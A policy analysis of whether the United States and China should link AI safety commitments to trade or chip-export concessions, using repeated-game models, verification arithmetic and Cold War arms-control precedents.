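A safety accord can't survive by itself here, because a cheater gets 6 points and a cooperator only 5. On trade, a cooperator gets 10 and a cheater 7, which leaves a margin of 3. When the governments link the two issues, cheating on either is punished on both, so a government that cheats on one may as well cheat on the other in the same round. Cheating on both yields 13 points and cooperating on both yields 15, so the accord now holds.

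### What happens when trade sours

The last two rows show the danger of linkage when cooperation on trade is worth 3 per round instead of 4, perhaps because each country has found other suppliers. Trade cooperation would still hold by itself, but the tied pair fails. The safety accord would have failed anyway without enough support from trade, so the effect of the link is to end trade cooperation too. The tied pair breaks down once trade cooperation is worth less than 3.2 per round, while trade alone could survive down to 2.8.

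McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, found this fragility in a more general version of the game, with several repeated prisoner's dilemmas running at once. Linking them made cooperation possible on issues where it would otherwise have been irrational. But such cooperation was "often very brittle" and could be destroyed by small changes in the payoffs or by adding or removing an issue. Suppose the governments add limits on military AI to the original pair, with *c* = 1 and *t* = 5. Cooperating on all three issues is then worth 17.5 and cheating on all three yields 18, so cooperation fails on all of them. Removing trade would also end the safety accord, which can't survive alone. A safety accord that relied on the two-month extension of the trade truce would have needed rescuing before the end of 2026.

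Whether tying the issues helps also depends on how much the players value the future. With the original numbers, trade cooperation alone holds if δ is at least 0.43, the tied pair if it is at least 0.54, and the safety accord alone only if it is at least 0.67. Tying the issues therefore saves the safety accord when δ is between 0.54 and 0.67. Between 0.43 and 0.54, it destroys trade cooperation that would have survived alone, because a player who expects punishment on both issues, and doesn't value the future enough to be deterred, cheats on both immediately. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, derive this range and suggest that a casual reader of the earlier literature might miss it.

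Governments could avoid this by dropping the link when it stops being useful. Limão proves that having the option to punish across issues never reduces the cooperation governments can sustain, because they can always choose to punish each issue separately. The harm comes from insisting on the link when it can no longer deter cheating. But dropping it may be awkward, because if Washington announces that a breach of the safety accord will no longer affect trade, it also tells Beijing that the penalty for a breach is now smaller.

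### Where the extra enforcement comes from

Much of this theory comes from research on price-fixing. Two airlines that compete on many routes may avoid undercutting each other on one route for fear of a price war on all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when competing in several markets helps firms keep prices high. They began by showing that it makes no difference when the firms and markets are identical and costs rise in proportion to output, a result Spagnolo summarizes in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (1999).

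The same holds for governments. If Washington and Beijing tie together two accords that each have *c* = 2 and *t* = 6, cooperation is worth 10 and cheating yields 12. Both values are double those for a single accord, so the link makes neither accord safer. A weak accord needs to be tied to a stronger one. Tying an AI incident channel to an equally fragile agreement on military crisis communication would make neither safer, at least in this simple model.

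Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, found an exception when the temptation to cheat varies from round to round. An agreement on one issue has to withstand the round when temptation is highest. An agreement covering a large number of similar issues only has to withstand roughly the average temptation, because some temptations will be high when others are low. This requires many issues on which the temptation to cheat varies independently. The United States and China have only a few, and a crisis over Taiwan would probably increase the temptation to cheat on all of them at once.

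Spagnolo showed that identical issues can also support each other if a government values a success on one less when it already has a success on the other. Economists call such issues substitutes. Losing both hurts more than the two separate losses combined, and cheating on both at once brings less than twice the satisfaction of cheating on one. If the issues are complements, so that each success makes the other more valuable, linking them weakens enforcement. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* recommends giving complements to separate, independent national agencies, whose different goals can make their threats more credible. It isn't clear whether trade and AI safety are substitutes or complements for Washington and Beijing. Both governments gave the two subjects to the same officials in 2026, which would be the wrong arrangement if the subjects are complements.

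Limão asks whether linkage creates enforcement power or only moves it from one issue to another. In the model, two countries set tariffs and tax a polluting industry. Each would like to set its tariff too high and its pollution tax too low. If the two policies are independent and tariffs are easier to enforce, linking them raises pollution taxes but also tariffs. Consumers then pay more for imports, and they or others who lose may oppose the link even if it benefits the country as a whole.

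In the numerical example, nothing was lost on trade because the trade agreement had 3 points to spare. Real trade negotiators may have already used up this margin by opening markets as far as the threat of retaliation can sustain. A truce that has to be renewed after two months doesn't seem to have much enforcement power to spare for other issues.

Linkage creates new enforcement power in Limão's model when cheating on one issue makes cheating on the other less attractive. Raising a tariff, for example, increases domestic production and therefore pollution, which gives the government a reason not to cut the pollution tax at the same time. This works only if the pollution crosses borders and governments care enough about it, and it can fail if industries that compete with imports are politically powerful. Soybeans and AI safety have no such connection, so linking them would at best move enforcement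 power from one to the other.

### Accidents and false alarms

The calculations so far assume that cooperation ends only when somebody cheats. In practice, relations also break down because of accidents, misunderstandings and unrelated quarrels. Suppose trade relations break down in 10% of years and safety talks in 20%, independently of each other. If the governments keep the two separate, the safety talks have an 80% chance of surviving a given year. If a breakdown in either suspends both, the talks survive only when neither breaks down, so their chance falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

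The average wait for a breakdown in the safety talks drops from five years to about three and a half. The effect on trade is larger, as its chance of surviving the year falls from 90% to 72%. The chance of losing both in the same year rises from 2% to 28%, which is perhaps the worst effect for two nuclear powers that need some way of talking to each other.

The link might still be worthwhile if it deters enough cheating. It would have to reduce the safety talks' own breakdowns from 20% of years to about 11% to bring their chance of survival back to 80%. The link also does less harm if breakdowns in trade and safety tend to coincide. If trade relations only broke down in years when the safety talks were going to fail anyway, the link would not cause any additional failures.

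*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives a similar example with two markets, each with a one in four chance of a bad period. Tying them raises the chance that cooperation collapses in both from 1/16 to 7/16, because a bad period in either market then ends cooperation in both.

Thomas then studied firms that can't see each other's prices. When a firm sells nothing, it doesn't know whether its rival undercut it or customers stayed away. In the model, firms have to start a price war after a bad period even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. An AI accord could face the same problem. If a Chinese model attacked an American bank and Beijing called it an accident, Washington might believe this and still feel it had to react, since excusing every such attack would encourage deliberate ones.

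Trade and AI safety resemble two markets, one transparent and one in which cheating is hard to see. Thomas found that linking such markets doesn't help if the opaque one can already sustain some cooperation alone, because the harsher punishment would only fall on innocent firms. If it can't, linkage may help, but not if false alarms occur more than half the time, because the firms would then lose more from repeated disruption of the transparent market than they gained from cooperation in the opaque one. A safety accord too weak to survive alone is therefore a reasonable candidate for linkage, provided most of the alarms are real.

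Milder punishments reduce the damage from false alarms. In the original numerical example, a government that cheats only on safety gets 6 points instead of 5, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 point would deter it. If trade is suspended for one round, the government loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. If trade ends forever, it loses 6, which is more than is needed to deter cheating and too much to lose over a misunderstanding.

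Trade lawyers have also tried to stop disputes from spreading. The WTO's rules limit when a country may retaliate in a different area from the violation. Chisik and Onder (2017) analysed this rule along with one that limits the size of the retaliation, and concluded that together they permit more trade liberalization. Ecuador's case was therefore an exception in a system generally designed to contain disputes.

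### Do linked promises hold in practice?

There is less evidence on whether linkage helps states keep agreements than on whether it helps them reach agreements. In 2013, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* noted that the evidence that linkage keeps states committed to their agreements consisted of a few case studies and indirect statistical tests.

Another article from that year, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013), examines the alliances of buffer states, which are states between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Rivals tend to invade such states, so allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Allies still violated their obligations to buffer states less often when the treaty also covered trade, so trade provisions may well help in easier cases too. But the difference may arise because governments include trade in treaties with partners they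 already intend to defend. A broken alliance is also easy to recognize, because everyone can see whether the ally sent its army.

Montez and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, one with a greater temptation to cheat than the other. Some had the same partner in both games and others had a different partner in each. When the chance of another round was moderate, having the same partner did not increase cooperation on average, although the theory predicted that it would. More pairs cooperated in both games, but more also cheated in both, and cooperation in only one game became less common. When one player cheated in one game, the other often retaliated in both.

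A second experiment let players see the result of the harder game before playing the easier one. Average cooperation again failed to rise, even though this order should have made linkage especially effective. Unlike governments, the players had only small sums of money at stake and couldn't negotiate a milder rule. Still, the results suggest that players readily use the link, and that the resulting punishments can cancel out the gains.

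Another problem with trade sanctions is that the target can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, considered groups of countries that impose tariffs on those that refuse to help with a common problem such as climate change. The economist William Nordhaus had shown that such "climate clubs" could work if the targets don't retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg allowed retaliation and concluded that "at best, linkage is risky," because it either had no advantage or produced two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does.

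They also ran an experiment. Groups attempted linkage less often when it required a majority vote than when a single player could force it on them, but they were more likely to succeed and did better overall. This favours a penalty that Washington and Beijing write into an accord together over one that Washington announces alone. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 showed how it might respond to a unilateral penalty.

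Even an agreed penalty hurts the government that imposes it. In the numerical example, a government that ends trade over a safety breach loses 4 points every round. Once the breach has happened, both sides would gain by forgetting it and resuming trade, and a government that expects this has less to fear if it cheats. Limão acknowledges the problem and argues that it typically reduces how much cooperation governments can sustain, whether or not they link issues. A short suspension is more believable than a permanent break because the punisher also loses less.

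### Cheating has to be visible

Limão assumes that, at the end of every round, each government sees what the other did. That is fairly realistic for tariffs, since exporters notice when they have to pay more. For AI, how realistic it is depends on what the accord covers.

Suppose a government can break the safety accord in secret while continuing to trade honestly. Each round, it gets 6 points from cheating on safety and 4 from trade, for a total of 10, until the other side finds out. After that it gets nothing. If the chance of discovery in each round is *p*, cheating is worth 10/(1 − 0.6(1 − *p*)), compared with 15 for honest cooperation.

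| Chance of discovery each round | Value of secret cheating | Value of cooperating | Does the accord hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| 50% | 14.3 | 15 | Yes, barely |
| 25% | 18.2 | 15 | No |
| 0% | 25 | 15 | No |

The accord needs a discovery rate of at least 44% to deter cheating. Putting more trade at stake lowers the required rate. If cooperation on trade were worth 10 points a round instead of 4, a discovery rate of 22% would be enough, but each false alarm would put more trade at risk. If cheating is never discovered, no amount of trade will deter it.

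Some AI commitments would pass this test more easily than others. Each government can see whether the other attends meetings or answers messages on the incident channel. A promise to report serious incidents is harder to check, because Washington would learn of one that Beijing hadn't reported only if the news came out another way. Victims may reveal an attack, as Hugging Face's case suggests, but an incident that stays inside one laboratory might never become public. Limits on what laboratories train, or on how armies use AI, would be even harder to check. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model.

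The other government also has to know who was responsible. Nobody suggests that Washington ordered the attack on Hugging Face. If a similar attack hit a Chinese bank, Beijing would have to decide whether the US government had broken its promise, had failed to supervise a company, or had not expected the attack either. Punishing all three in the same way would give Washington a reason to supervise its companies, but it would also let a single laboratory's mistake interrupt trade between the two countries.

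The incident channel could help with this. A government that quickly explains an accident and shares technical evidence gives the other side a reason not to retaliate. The evidence matters because a cheater would offer the same explanation. In Thomas's model, a firm that secretly cuts its prices can keep blaming bad luck for its rival's poor sales. A trade penalty would therefore be safest if it applied only to breaches both governments can confirm, such as concealing an incident that later becomes public.

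## Trading chips or tariff relief for AI safety commitments

The real proposal closest to the package in the worked example is what Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. Washington turned down such a deal in 2024, and Singer thinks it should refuse again. Other analysts would consider one, and some would tighten the controls first to make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

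### Tightening controls to gain leverage

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls for a narrow dialogue on safety alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign on chips. He led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He thinks that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

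Writing just before the May 2026 summit, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. He believes that closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, because China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. Beijing would then feel so threatened by American AI, he argues, that it would welcome an agreement placing even modest limits on it. It would also comply, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating. McGuire rejects both easing the controls in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI disaster to frighten China into cooperating, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

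Under this approach, Washington would tighten the controls whatever Beijing did and would refuse to discuss them in the dialogue. China would get no relief for signing, so this is not linkage as Stein defines it. For China to sign in the worked example, the accord alone would have to become worth more than zero to it, instead of −1.

The Chinese beliefs that McGuire describes may support the opposite conclusion. If Chinese strategists think that the Soviet Union lost by making concessions, they may refuse to negotiate until they have caught up. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, observes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when it was well behind, but accepted limits on its long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly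 caught up.

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, supports tighter controls for a different reason. Domino Theory reports that the company argues that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will rush out products with less testing. If so, tighter controls would be useful even without an accord, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its competitors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that safety talks will become harder if Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying.

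### Easing controls to get an accord

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at CFR, told The Wire China that loosening or removing the chip controls would be "a trade worth considering" if a safety agreement required it, but he would not give them up unilaterally. He had supported the controls in January 2023. By 2026 he thought they had left China only about six months behind and had made it harder for the US and China to cooperate against criminals and terrorists, who will be able to use any powerful "open-weight" model, meaning one that people can download. He wants both governments to review models before release and to stop developers from making the most powerful ones open-weight.

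Mallaby bases his belief that China might agree on an eight-day book tour, during which he had about 30 conversations on AI. He was surprised by how often people brought up safety without prompting. But he also reports that his Chinese translator warned him the Communist Party was reluctant to do anything but accelerate. He is certain that failing to try for a deal would be a mistake, but admits he isn't certain one is possible.

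Mallaby and his colleague McGuire debated the chip controls in Mallaby's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. They disagree more about how much the American lead matters than about its size. Mallaby thinks a few months matter little compared with the time it takes to put AI to use in companies and armies. McGuire expects the controls to have more effect as models need more chips. He said that under Huawei's own plans, its best chip would go from about five times worse than Nvidia's best to seventeen times worse within two years. If so, access to American chips will be worth more to China later, and Washington would be trading it away early by making a deal now.

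Chinese writers also want looser controls, but they tend not to offer safety commitments in return. Fudan University says that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. On that view, China need not offer anything in exchange for the lifting of the controls. Xiao (2026), the deputy director of Tsinghua's security-studies centre, asks for less. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, he suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington would give up little by agreeing, because a short delay in new restrictions would not give Chinese laboratories any chips they lack today.

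### Keeping chips out of the talks

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject any bargain in which one side gives something up in return for action by the other. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They oppose letting China buy more powerful chips in exchange for limits on its open-source models. They would also bar the United States from using the talks to hold back Chinese AI, which might make the arrangement easier for Beijing to accept.

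Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already thought the policy was in its own interest, so the two only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. Kimmel likewise says that officials already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there.

Sheehan (2026), Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, reaches the same conclusion in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan argues that the safety problem changes constantly and that progress requires a real and sustained desire to solve it, so measures adopted as a "half-hearted concession" to another country would fail. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips, Sheehan says, the Americans should walk away.

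This argument is persuasive for research and testing, since a reluctant laboratory could run every required test without trying hard to find anything. It is less persuasive for commitments with a simple, visible result. Anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published a powerful model, and it matters little how willingly the company held back. Similarly, Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol was lukewarm, but it was enough to bring the treaty into force.

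Concessions may also be unnecessary. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. If Chinese institutions are taking up such work for their own reasons, Washington would be trading chips for something it could get without them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives another example. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But that was a statement of principle, and Beijing may still want concessions in return for anything that constrains its laboratories.

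### Why chips are different from soybeans

Letting China buy H200 chips in exchange for an AI accord would allow its laboratories to train stronger models, which are what the accord is supposed to make safe. Chip exports and AI safety are therefore not separable issues. Cheaper access to the American soybean market, by contrast, would leave the accord worth about as much to Washington as before.

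The worked example can include this as an extra loss to the United States, *d*, from stronger Chinese AI. The accord is still worth +4 to the United States and −1 to China, and the concession, before counting *d*, is still worth −2 to the United States and +3 to China. If the concession is chips, the whole package is worth 2 − *d* to the United States.

| Extra American loss, *d* | United States | China | Outcome |
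|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (soybeans) | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| 1 | +1 | +2 | Both accept |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | The United States gains nothing |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | The United States refuses |
| 3, with a further Chinese concession | +0.5 | +0.5 | Both accept |

In the last row, China adds an unrelated concession, such as a promise to buy more American coal, that lowers its own payoff by 1.5 and raises the United States' by 1.5. Any amount between 1 and 2 would work. Once *d* reaches 4, no concession of this kind can save the package, because the United States would need at least 2 and China has only 2 to give.

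Selling fewer chips may work better. Suppose *d* is 3 and the harm is proportional to the number sold. If Washington sells 60% of the chips, it loses 3 instead of 5 and ends up at +1, while Beijing ends up at +0.8. Both do better than with the full sale and the coal, because each chip sold harms Washington more than it benefits Beijing.

The harm may not be proportional to the number of chips sold, though. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power of its own to train a leading model in a reasonable time. If so, a sale that gave China enough would do most of the harm, and the chips sold before and after it would matter much less.

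The size of *d* also depends on the accord. This makes the preferences non-separable, like those of a diner who wants white wine with fish but red with beef. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou analysed such preferences in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004). They modelled a government that can use sanctions to influence another's policy, where each side cares about the combination of policy and sanctions.

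Washington's preferences about chips could depend on what the accord achieves. If it reliably kept Chinese laboratories from releasing models that can hack into banks, extra chips would do less harm, and *d* might be 1. If it only set up a channel for reporting incidents, the chips would be nearly as dangerous as with no accord, and *d* might be 3. Negotiators trading chips for an accord would therefore have to settle its text and the number of chips together. Even if they follow Brookings and Carnegie's advice not to trade the two, a decision on chips elsewhere in government will still change what the accord is worth.

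Non-separable preferences can also make a threat more believable. China has no reason to change its behaviour if Washington would keep its controls, or drop them, whatever China did. But if Washington really prefers loose controls with a good accord and tight controls without one, Beijing can expect it to act accordingly. Lacy and Niou also point out that sanctions seem less effective than they are if we look only at those that governments impose, since a successful threat never has to be carried out.

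Safety research has the same problem as chips, on a smaller scale, because learning to test for a dangerous capability can help a laboratory build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique if it would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

### Does it matter who gains more?

Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about whether states refuse beneficial agreements because a rival would benefit more. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that they do, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He described a state's satisfaction with a deal as

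*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. With *d* at 1, the chip package gives the United States 1 and China 2, so American satisfaction is 1 − *k*. If *k* is above 1, Washington rejects a deal that would leave it better off. The calculation requires comparing American points with Chinese ones, which the original example avoided.

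Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that this sensitivity depends on circumstances. States worry about a partner's gains when the partner could use them to attack, and much less when war would be too damaging to be a realistic option. This explains better than a fixed *k* why Washington would treat soybeans and chips differently. The term *d* already includes the harm a stronger China could do, so applying Grieco's formula as well would count part of that harm twice.

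In another article from 1991, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal showed that the problem is most severe when only two states matter. With more states, two that cooperate both gain on the rest, and the gap between them matters less. AI looks close to the two-state case. Mallaby says that only the United States and China have an independent "tech stack", the full set of technologies from chips to models. Still, if the two governments are mainly worried about criminals and terrorists, an accord could strengthen both against a common threat.

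### Who goes first

The United States can reimpose a tariff soon after China breaks a promise, but it can't take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. If Washington delivered all the chips and China then ignored the accord, China would get its +3 and the United States would get −2 − *d*. If *d* is 1, that is −3, and probably worse, since the chips do more harm without an accord. McGuire notes that halting exports would take a few years to have its full effect. He also thinks any agreement China signed today would be impossible to verify, so the chips might be in use long before Washington learned of a breach.

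Washington could deliver the chips in instalments. With four equal batches, each would put 0.75 points at risk, and Washington could withhold the next one if China broke its commitments. After the last batch, it would have nothing left to withhold unless China still wanted newer chips.

Another possibility is to rent computing power to Chinese companies from American-controlled data centres. McGuire concedes that this would give Washington more control than exporting chips, if it could shut off everything the Chinese companies were doing. Mallaby objects that cloud providers may not know which accounts are Chinese, because companies can hide their identity. The American rules of November 2026 made such rentals harder.

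The main drawback of revocable access is that it appeals much less to Beijing. According to Fudan University, China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or uncontrollable. China may therefore offer less in return, offsetting what Washington gains by being able to withdraw the concession.

A Chinese breach could also be irreversible. Suppose China promised to stop its companies from publishing their most powerful models. If a company published one after the chips had arrived, people all over the world would download copies that nobody could recall. Washington would know about the breach at once, but the accord would have lost much of its value and the chips would still be in China.

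### What a chip licence is worth now

By November 2026 the H200 had become an odd thing to offer Beijing, because the Chinese government was keeping most of the chips out even though Washington had licensed them, Nvidia had made them and Chinese companies wanted them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the stockpile in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

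On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Three days later, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese as they tried to build their own chips.

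Chinese companies want American hardware, although Bessent's remark could suggest otherwise. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The American licence conditions that Fudan University blamed in May may still matter, but the November reports suggest that Beijing's fear of dependence was by then the bigger obstacle.

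If chips are traded for AI safety commitments, how much the Chinese government values the chips matters more than how much Chinese companies do, because the government would sign the accord. In the worked example, China gains 3 from the full concession. If Beijing lets in only a few chips, the concession might be worth only 0.5 to China. The United States would also lose less from it, but the deal would fail because China loses 1 from the accord.

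Beijing seems to want some of these chips, and for a purpose that would worry Washington. In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. The total might be fewer than 200,000. A small sale would therefore go largely to training more capable Chinese models, and *d* could be large for each chip.

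Washington could offer something better, such as Nvidia's more advanced B30A. As of May, it had not agreed to loosen controls on that chip. It could also offer the machines China needs to make good chips itself. Beijing would probably value those machines most because they would reduce its dependence on American suppliers, but for the same reason Washington would lose the most by offering them.

Beijing may also be holding back approvals partly to bargain. A buyer who seems uninterested can ask for better terms, and Xi was still requesting looser controls in September.

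### What both sides learned in 2025

Washington had presented its chip controls as a matter of national security, but in 2025 it changed them repeatedly during trade talks. In April it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. Bessent described the H20 at the time as a negotiating chip in the talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to China's supply of rare earth magnets. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the far more powerful H200.

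Another exchange took place between those two decisions. In October, soon after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. At the end of the month both governments suspended their newest measures, but the American ban on Nvidia's best chips stayed in place. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), a summary of an interview, calls the mutual suspension "freeze-for-freeze". McGuire thought China gained more from it, because Chinese companies could keep closing the technology gap during the pause.

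Beijing could reasonably conclude that the chip controls were negotiable and that rare earths gave it effective leverage. If China can get the controls eased by withholding minerals, it has less reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange. Americans learned how much their industry depended on Chinese minerals and that a concession on chips could restart supplies. Supplies had still not fully recovered by September 2026, so Americans may also have learned to ask for delivery before making concessions.

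The American reversals probably also reduced what China would offer in return for later concessions. A Chinese company that saw the H20 banned and permitted again within three months would hesitate to plan a data centre around the H200. The H200 decision came without any Chinese commitment on AI safety, so when the two governments began discussing AI in 2026, Washington had already given away the chip concession it was most willing to make.

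### Tariff relief instead

A tariff cut is easy to observe and reverse, and it adds little to China's AI capability, so *d* is close to zero. In the worked example, the cut would only need to be worth more than 1 to China to make up for the accord. A cut might be enough to secure a commitment to report serious incidents. Cheaper exports of household goods seem less likely to persuade Beijing to limit its most advanced models, which it regards as vital to its future.

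Sheehan's objection applies to tariffs too, because it concerns the quality of safety work done in exchange for any concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would also rule out a tariff deal within the dialogue. Such a deal would be difficult in practice as well, because the planned American tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods are already in exchange for Chinese cuts on the same amount of American goods. Any tariff relief for AI safety commitments would have to be additional.

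By late November the two governments had not completed even that exchange. They seemed to have left the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An AI condition added then could delay a tariff deal that both governments wanted anyway.

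## Compartmentalization: keeping talks apart from other disputes

Compartmentalization means keeping talks on one issue going regardless of disputes on others. MacCarthy and Schonander, Kimmel and Sheehan recommend, in different ways, trying to protect the AI safety talks from disputes over chips and tariffs. This approach gives up the leverage of linkage, in which negotiators trade concessions on chips or tariffs for agreement on AI safety, but it means a trade dispute doesn't have to end the safety talks.

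### How to recognize it

A government that compartmentalizes can still complain loudly about other disputes. Bessent could protest about rare earths and discuss AI incidents on the same day. Silence about a dispute is weak evidence of compartmentalization, because a government that says nothing about chips may still plan to cancel the next AI meeting over them.

Sequencing, or dealing with issues one after another, can also look like separation while keeping the issues linked, because progress on one is often a condition for discussing the next. If Beijing agreed to discuss AI incidents only after Washington eased its chip controls, the AI talks would depend on chip policy even though the two subjects never shared an agenda.

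Refusing to make concessions on other issues in return for an AI agreement is not enough to keep the talks separate from other disputes. Washington declined in 2024 to ease chip controls in return for safety commitments, but it could still have walked out of the AI talks over Taiwan. Conversely, a government could offer to buy soybeans in return for an accord, be turned down, and continue the talks.

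Nobody can confirm that the talks are compartmentalized until a dispute elsewhere is serious enough to give one side a reason to leave them. Both governments have to keep the talks separate, because either can end the separation alone.

### Kissinger's linkage and Carter's attempt to avoid it

The Nixon administration rejected compartmentalization on principle. In February 1969 Nixon wrote to his senior officials that confrontation with the Soviet Union in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. Kissinger wanted Soviet help with ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East, so he withheld things Moscow wanted, including trade and talks on limiting nuclear missiles. The missile talks began that November anyway, and Moscow never gave him much help over Vietnam.

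In 1972 the Soviet leaders declined to link arms control to the Vietnam War. On 8 May Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, weeks after American bombs had damaged Soviet merchant ships in one of those harbours. Leonid Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later and signed the first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. He wanted the agreements and probably also feared driving Washington closer to China, which Nixon had visited in February.

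From the start, President Carter tried to keep arms control separate from other disputes. His administration criticized Soviet treatment of dissidents in 1977 while insisting that this had no bearing on the missile talks. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance defended the separation, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, warned in March 1978 that Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa would complicate the talks. The separation lasted long enough for Carter and Brezhnev to sign a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments still broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

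Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that some linkage exists whether or not a diplomat wants it, because everything a great power does affects how others see it. Carter's experience with SALT II supports this, since a president who refuses to link two issues may still need the votes of senators who do. But the Senate could block SALT II because it was a treaty. An exchange of AI testing methods does not need ratification, so Congress would have fewer opportunities to stop it.

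### What holds talks together

Officials who work on only one subject have something to lose if their talks stop, and they have no tariff negotiation that a suspension could help. The AI talks of 2026 lack this protection because the officials who run them also bargain over tariffs. For them, calling off an AI session may be a way to show anger about another dispute without losing much.

A narrow agenda gives the two sides fewer reasons to walk out. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. But Beijing would also lose less by leaving, because the excluded subjects include the ones it cares about most.

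With a fixed calendar, the next meeting happens unless somebody cancels it, which requires a decision and usually an explanation. Without a calendar, a government can end the talks by not proposing a date, as happened to the second round of the Geneva talks. In September 2026 the two governments named a month for one further meeting, which is more than they did in 2024 but much less than a fixed calendar.

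Unofficial channels can continue when governments stop talking. In "Track II" talks, former officials and experts meet without serving officials. "Track 1.5" talks include serving officials as well. The Tsinghua centre began working with Brookings on AI and security in October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). It held the thirteenth round of its dialogue with American experts on the subject in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that more than 30 people took part, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. They worked on sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each side means by "loss of control".

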